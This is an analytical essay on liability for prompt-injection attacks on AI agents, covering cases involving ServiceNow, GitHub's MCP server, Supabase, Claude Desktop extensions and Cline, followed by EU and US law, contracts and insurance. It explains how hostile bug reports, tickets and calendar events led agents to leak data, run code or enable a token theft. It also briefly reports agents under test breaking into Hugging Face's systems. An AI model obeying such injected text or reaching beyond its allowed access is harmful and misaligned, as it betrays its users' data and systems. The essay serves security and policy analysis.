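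AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Acting Against Each Other* (2025) reports that Costello called the discovery alarming because certain default settings are expected to produce this behaviour, which "isn't a bug in the AI". He said these settings are easy to overlook. He advised customers to separate powerful agents from harmless ones and to require approval before an agent edits records or sends email.

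ServiceNow had the means to change its product. CyberScoop reports that AppOmni's research also led to the discovery of a vulnerability in Now Assist and a related component, for which ServiceNow released patched versions. ServiceNow treated that problem as a flaw but left each customer to deal with the defaults.

Salesforce changed its defaults and ServiceNow did not, perhaps partly because ServiceNow's change would have been more disruptive. Blocking unknown addresses is a nuisance for some Salesforce customers, while turning off recruitment by default would disable one of Now Assist's distinctive features until customers switched it back on. Agent ownership does not explain the difference, because customers build their own agents on both platforms.

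### Honest servers, hostile text

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described an attack involving products from two companies. The test user had connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user's GitHub account had a public code repository, where anyone could post a bug report, and several private ones.

When the user asked Claude to look at the open reports, Claude read a hostile one and followed the instructions in it. Claude fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public one. The leaked details included the test user's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asked for approval before each tool call, but Invariant Labs said many users had chosen "Always Allow".

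Invariant Labs found no flaw in the GitHub MCP server's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, which its own commercial software can enforce. DevClass wrote in the headline of *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that the vulnerability has "no obvious fix".

GitHub could arguably have done more to stop this attack than Invariant Labs suggested. All three parts of the lethal trifecta came through its server, which fetched the stranger's text and the private data and then published the result. A server that was read-only or limited to one repository would have stopped this leak whichever model the user had chosen. GitHub could not have prevented a similar leak through another company's mail tool.

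The Supabase case, published in July 2025, also needed only one MCP server. Supabase hosts databases, and developers can query them from the code editor Cursor through Supabase's MCP server. The security company General Analysis described a developer who asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table and write its contents back into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

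Willison notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) that the agent used a credential that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each user can see. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass these rules, but acknowledged that the server had a higher privilege in this case. The company also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

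Supabase still accepted more responsibility than ServiceNow had. It admitted, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", that its guardrails, including warnings around query results, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It noted that many people who build software with AI have no security team and work directly on live databases, and said it was "up to us" to help them. It planned to introduce credentials with narrower permissions and a stricter mode for databases with real customer data.

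Supabase mainly advised developers never to connect an agent to live data. Its server's setup instructions now offer read-only access as an option. This would stop an agent from writing stolen data into a ticket, but Supabase warns that injection remains the main danger even in read-only mode. The protection also depends on developers choosing the setting, and they may never have heard of the attack.

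### A calendar event that runs code

Anthropic was more reluctant to accept responsibility when a user had combined the tools. Claude Desktop extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic distributes through its marketplace and that run on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who had connected Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs.

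On 9 February 2026, LayerX published an attack in which a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, which Claude followed. Whoever wrote the event could then control the computer. LayerX said Anthropic had decided not to fix the flaw "at this time".

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the user must have installed the tools and allowed them to run without confirmation prompts. LayerX said the attack needed no confirmation. Both statements can be true if the testers had already turned the prompts off.

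Outside experts quoted in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) disagreed about who should act. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, said that agents are meant to link actions together and that companies should control which extensions their staff use, though he also thought Anthropic should improve the boundaries between permissions. Rock Lambros, who runs a security company, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a closed-off environment for Claude Code and then released the extensions without one.

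Lambros has the better argument. Users chose the two tools, but Anthropic wrote the app that passes text between them. Anthropic could require new approval whenever outside text leads to a command on the computer, without inspecting every extension. LayerX says Copilot, Atlas and Comet all asked for permission before going beyond the user's request, though LayerX ran the test itself and sells browser security.

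### The attack that reached Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding tool, and developers had installed its extension about five million times. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. They used Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub, let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the agent, and allowed it to run commands.

Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's users:

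1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of a bug report. Claude follows them and installs a package that contains the attacker's code. In tests on a copy of Cline's repository, it did so every time.
2. The agent's job has few permissions, but it shares a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that publishes Cline's nightly release. The attacker's code replaces files in the cache.
3. The nightly job loads the altered files, which run with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.
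4. The attacker uses a stolen token to publish a new version, and users install it.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company before publishing it on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the package library, and left the exposed one working. Khan passed on an anonymous message claiming that stolen credentials were still valid, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

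On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. It was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no theft of user data, and a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

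SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the token. An outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test exploit before he published it and then used the injection flaw. Khan also saw signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. If the attacker took the token then, a reply to Khan's first report might have prevented the attack.

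Cline accepted the blame. It told Khan its response time had been "unacceptable", and Rizwan described the agent's setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands). Cline removed the sorting agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and gave up long-lived npm tokens.

Other companies' products made the attack easier. GitHub changed its cache rules in November, which let an attacker replace files within minutes. Two marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, so a token for nightly versions could also publish the main product. According to Rizwan, npm's management page showed no active tokens while the exposed one still worked. But Cline could have stopped the attack on its own by not letting the agent run commands.

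Cline's customers would not have learned about any of this from a certificate. Khan points out that the company advertised SOC 2 compliance while nobody answered reports sent to its security address.

### Does a single owner repair the product?

The table also includes Anthropic's dispute with Ox Security over how the official MCP software kits start a server.

| Case | Parts involved | Known attack by outsiders | Response | What changed |
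|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft's assistant and defences | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft accepted the flaw | Microsoft repaired the service |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce's agent, web form and trusted list | Demonstration only | Salesforce accepted the flaw | Salesforce blocked untrusted addresses; customers maintain the list |
| ServiceNow's defaults | ServiceNow's agents, the customer's settings | Demonstration only | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended | Documentation |
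| GitHub's MCP server | GitHub's server, Anthropic's app and model, the user's credential | Demonstration only | Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code | Advice to users |
| Supabase's MCP server | Supabase's server, Cursor's editor, the developer's credential | None reported, according to Supabase | Supabase said its guardrails were not enough | Mainly advice, with new options |
| Claude Desktop extensions | Anthropic's app and model, Google's calendar, another developer's extension | Demonstration only | Anthropic called it outside its threat model | No repair as of February 2026 |
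| Cline | Cline's job, Anthropic's agent, GitHub's cache, npm's tokens | Yes | Cline accepted the blame | Cline removed the agent and changed its release process |
| MCP start command | Official kits and the products built with them | Demonstration only | Anthropic called the behaviour expected | Separate products registered flaws; the kits kept the design |

One company controlled the main parts in the first three cases, and two of those cases ended in a full repair. Of the other five, only the Cline case did. This fits the idea that single owners repair their products while combinations end in advice, but eight cases are weak evidence. If ownership made no difference and the three full repairs were distributed at random among the eight cases, at least two repairs would fall in the single-owner group 29% of the time. Counting Supabase's new options as a full repair raises this to 50%.

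The exceptions suggest that a full repair requires a party that can change the assembled system for everyone affected and accepts that it is flawed. The attack on Cline crossed products from several companies, but Cline had assembled them itself and ran only one copy, so it could repair the combination by changing its own settings. Each user of GitHub's server assembles a separate combination, and no single party can change them all. ServiceNow could have changed its defaults for everyone but did not consider them a flaw.

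A single owner doesn't guarantee a quick or lasting fix either. Brave disputed Perplexity's fix for Comet, PromptArmor says Anthropic already knew of the weakness behind the Cowork file theft, and Manifold Security found the fix for Claude's Chrome extension incomplete.

### How catalogues record an injection

An entry in the CVE catalogue names a product and its vendor. The entry for EchoLeak, shown in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Microsoft as the vendor and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product, with only a dash in the version field. Customers do not install versions of Copilot as they do with ordinary software, so the entry does not identify an update for them to apply.

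The vulnerability ServiceNow patched, CVE-2025-12420, fits the CVE catalogue better than the recruitment defaults do. It comes with a list of repaired versions, which administrators can compare with what they have installed. They can't check for the recruitment defaults this way, because a customer with the newest version may still have them switched on.

A flaw that arises from a combination of components is harder to register as a CVE. In the GitHub case, an entry for the server would suggest an error in code that Invariant Labs considered sound, while an entry for Claude Desktop would miss other apps connected to the same server. In Ox's research, by contrast, one design choice led to registered flaws in several products. CVE totals are therefore a poor measure of how many underlying problems exist, and a survey based on them will tend to miss leaks caused by permissions and combinations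 of components.

Two OSV entries describe the Cline attack by its result. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) calls it an unauthorised publication, and *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) calls it malicious code, although Cline says no malicious code was delivered. Neither entry lists a CVE number, and neither title mentions prompt injection, so a search of the titles for injection attacks would miss the only one in the table that reached customers. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page records the event instead of the product and gives the injection as the reported cause.

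Severity scores don't show who should act either. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the usual scale, and Microsoft fixed it. The Claude Desktop attack scored 10, but LayerX's researcher set that score himself, and Anthropic did not accept that it had a flaw to fix.

### Who finds the flaws, and who tells

Security companies found most of these flaws, and many of them sell a remedy. AppOmni's report promotes its monitoring product, and Invariant Labs' promotes its scanner. Dissent (2025), in *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, relays that Noma had recently raised $100 million for a platform to secure AI agents. Selling a remedy gives researchers a reason to choose famous products and emphasise the worst outcome, but it doesn't make their findings false, and the affected vendors confirmed several of them.

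The sample may also overrepresent disputes, because a vendor's refusal makes news while a company that quietly repairs a flaw may never mention it. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, says AI vendors "almost universally" answered the company's reports with "It's not our problem." Microsoft and Salesforce did not respond that way, so the company's experience may reflect which flaws it reported and to whom.

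Real attacks are probably underrepresented among publicly known cases. The Cline attack became visible because the intruder published a package that anyone could inspect. A thief who used an agent to copy a customer list would have no reason to publish anything, and the theft might look routine in the company's logs. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is only as reliable as the vendor's ability to recognise such a theft in its records.

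## Who answers for the whole system in law and contract?

Microsoft, Salesforce and Cline accepted that their products were flawed and fixed them. When a supplier refuses to do so, anyone who has lost money or data needs a law or a contract that makes someone pay. The theft at the sales firm harmed both the firm and the customers whose details went to a stranger. The firm has contracts with its suppliers, but its customers have none with the model provider or the connector's vendor.

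### Who becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems intended for any of eight listed areas, including education and justice. An assistant that writes quotations for pumps is probably not high-risk.

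That would change if the firm used the assistant to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the list. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their output, including through inputs designed to make the model err. An instruction hidden in a CV fits that description, although the article does not mention prompt injection.

Article 25 determines who has to meet that requirement. A firm that builds such an assistant and uses it under its own name is already the provider. A firm that buys a finished product becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a bought email assistant to rank applicants would change its purpose in this way. Adding a connector to a bought recruitment system could be a substantial modification, if the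 supplier had not foreseen it in its assessment and it affected the system's compliance.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore makes one company responsible for the assembled product, which none of the voluntary responsibility matrices clearly does.

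The provider also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a component. It must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply, much like the interface document the sales firm wanted from its suppliers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A firm that used a hobbyist's open-source connector in its recruitment system would answer for the connector but could not demand documents from the hobbyist.

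Model providers must give documentation to firms that build on their models, even when the resulting system is not high-risk. It must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the intended tasks, the input formats and how the model interacts with other software, but it does not include attack success rates. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also describe their adversarial testing, in separate documentation that the EU's AI Office can request but a deployer may never see.

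Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure-based duties do not solve fragmented responsibility. Legislators have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Components, defects and stolen data

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including free ones, so that they do not compromise the product's security. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the flaw in its own product. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

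A consultancy that sold the sales assistant as a software product would therefore have to check the connector, even if a hobbyist wrote it. The sales firm would not have this duty if it built the assistant only for its own use. A single check before the sale might not be enough, because many MCP servers change without notice.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, though a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If a faulty component made the product defective, the claimant can also sue the component's maker. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to a hacker who exploited the defect, or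 exclude that liability by contract.

The directive covers only some of the harm that injections do. Companies cannot claim under it, and it covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. The retired teacher might have a claim if an injection made an assistant delete her photographs, but not if it sent her tax letter to a stranger, because a leak does not destroy the letter.

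The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, does cover leaks. The sales firm decides why and how its assistant uses customers' details, which makes it the "controller" of that data. It must take appropriate security measures, and customers can claim compensation for harm if it doesn't. In a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were adequate. The sales firm would therefore need evidence about how its assistant ran in practice, since a provider's system card could not show that the firm had chosen sensible permissions.

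### American law and the Air Canada chatbot

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may give no clear answer when an agent hacks someone. In its overview *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the American law firm Dickinson Wright argues that existing rules still apply to the companies involved. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. A business therefore cannot blame its AI assistant as if it were an employee acting for his own purposes.

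The best-known case on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages, even though another page on the airline's website had the correct rule.

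Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. That seems likely for ordinary mistakes, but the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind American courts. The case also did not involve a hijacked chatbot. If a stranger's injection made the sales assistant quote the wrong price to an innocent buyer, the buyer's position would resemble the passenger's, but a buyer who had planted the instruction himself could hardly claim to have been misled.

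Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract without a person reviewing it. If an injection made the firm's assistant order four hundred pumps, the manufacturer could rely on that rule to hold the firm to the order. The firm might argue that the attacker placed the order, and the outcome could depend on whether the manufacturer had reason to notice that something was wrong.

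Customers whose data leaked would probably sue for negligence. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion for congressional staff, they would have to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link. The sales firm would struggle to argue that the theft was unforeseeable, because security agencies have published warnings about this kind of attack. Its records of tests and permissions could help show that it had taken reasonable care.

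Courts have also let claims against suppliers go ahead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California accepted that the vendor of a hiring tool could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent (meaning the company, not its software). Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided that the supplier was liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle one open question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

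A supplier's advertising can also create liability. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and asked a court, among other things, to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. A provider that publishes the conditions of its injection tests would defend itself against such a claim more easily than one that promises a secure agent.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack did not involve prompt injection, but it led to several bills that would also affect hijacked agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October.

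MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Both could face criminal charges, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

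The bill might not cover the theft at the sales firm. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns access to computers without authorisation, but the assistant used a valid credential to read the firm's own database. The bill would apply more clearly if an injection made the assistant break into a manufacturer's system. If the firm had switched off approvals despite warnings, prosecutors could then cite that decision. The test for developers refers to an agent's ability to hack, so it might not cover a provider whose model was easily hijacked but poor at hacking.

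The bill is not law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says "announced". On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals for the Congress that convenes in January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

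His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is less opposed to liability. He told a House committee that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", as FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports.

### What suppliers' contracts leave to the customer

Contracts mostly shift responsibility towards the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest agent builders has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Anthropic's and Google's help pages likewise hold users responsible for what the companies' browser agents do.

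Contracts also limit what a supplier pays when it is at fault. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped each party's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 had a similar cap. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 set the limit at the greater of $100 or a year's payments for the service, and disclaimed responsibility for third-party services. Suppliers revise their terms often, so a customer has to check the version that applies to its contract.

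Suppose the sales firm pays its model provider $20,000 a year and the theft costs it $500,000. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, the provider would owe at most 4% of the loss, even if its own mistake had caused the theft. If the model had followed a hostile instruction within the 2% failure rate that the contract allowed, the provider might owe nothing.

Such a clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. The firm's customers could still sue the provider for negligence, although they might struggle to show that the provider owed them a duty. If they won, the provider might try to recover the money from the firm. Making the firm "solely responsible" therefore affects who pays in the end, but it gives the firm no more control over the model.

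Providers have a commercial reason for the caps. At 0.1 harmful events a year, the firm's expected annual loss is $50,000. A provider that covered this in full would have to raise its price from $20,000 to about $70,000. If the firm left the classifier off, expected events would rise to 1.5 a year and the expected loss to $750,000. Unless the provider checked everyone's settings, careful customers would then pay for careless customers' losses.

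### Who should own the end-to-end claim?

Somebody has to state that injected instructions will rarely make the whole assistant do harm, and answer for that statement if it is false. The table compares the parties that could do this.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Ability to test | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Tools, permissions and the decision to switch off | Knows the combination and its purpose, but not the model's training | Can attack the complete assistant, if it has the skills | Often limited |
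| Agent platform | Harness, defaults and warnings | Can see the settings of many customers | Can test common combinations | Varies widely |
| Model provider, for its own product with default settings | Model, safeguards and defaults | Knows its test results, but not what the user's accounts contain | Best placed to test what it ships | Usually the greatest, but contracts cap it |
| Outside certifier | None | Depends on what others disclose | Independent, but tied to one version | Usually small |
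| Insurer | Only through the conditions of its policy | Depends on what the applicant declares | Can require tests | Good, unless many claims arrive together |

Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that the deployer, as the agent's owner, has ultimate responsibility. He uses Promise Theory, which analyses cooperation between independent parties and starts from the rule that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. He reasons that the model only supplies a reply, and whoever runs the agent can decline to act on it.

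The argument works for the sales firm, whose harness could have blocked the request for fifty records. It is less convincing when the firm cannot judge what it is accepting, as with a hosted connector whose code it cannot inspect. Burgess also gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services. In the retired teacher's case, that would put the burden on the person least able to carry it. Burgess accepts that most disputes will end in a compromise based on what several parties did.

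Deployers also lack information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have unpublished test results. A large customer might obtain these under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm usually has only public information.

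A company that sells an agent platform could fill part of the gap, since it knows which tools each customer has combined. Mick McNeil, who runs one that sells to banks, says that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". He told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that his product relies on limiting each agent to the tools and data an administrator has approved. A vendor can reasonably guarantee that such limits work, but not that the administrator chose the right ones.

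Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give outside certifiers a larger role. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Warner introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Vetting would help buyers who cannot run their own tests. But a certifier that examined the assistant in March would know nothing about a connector the firm added in April and could not switch the assistant off.

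An insurer covering the sales firm would expect to pay fifteen times as much in claims with the classifier off, so it would probably make the classifier a condition of the policy. The insurer's main difficulty is that many customers may depend on the same model. With 10,000 similar firms, claims would average $500 million a year. If the same injected text worked against all of them and each suffered one theft in the same month, that month's claims would total $5 billion.

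Keith reports that the congressional panel discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. A similar fund could pay the victims of a mass prompt injection attack, but someone would still have to show that each agent was safe enough to insure.

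When a business assembles its own assistant, the deployer is the best owner of the end-to-end claim because only it knows the whole combination and can change or stop it. Suppliers should answer for the evidence they give the deployer, and insurance can cover losses the deployer could not pay. For a finished product with default settings, the supplier should own the claim because it chose the combination and can test exactly what customers receive.

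A business customer should become responsible for the whole system when it adds a tool or loosens a permission that the supplier's tests did not cover. Article 25 already works roughly this way for high-risk systems. Consumers need a different rule, because the teacher is no better able to test a combination after she clicks "Always allow". A supplier that offers her a connector and a button that removes approvals should test the two together.
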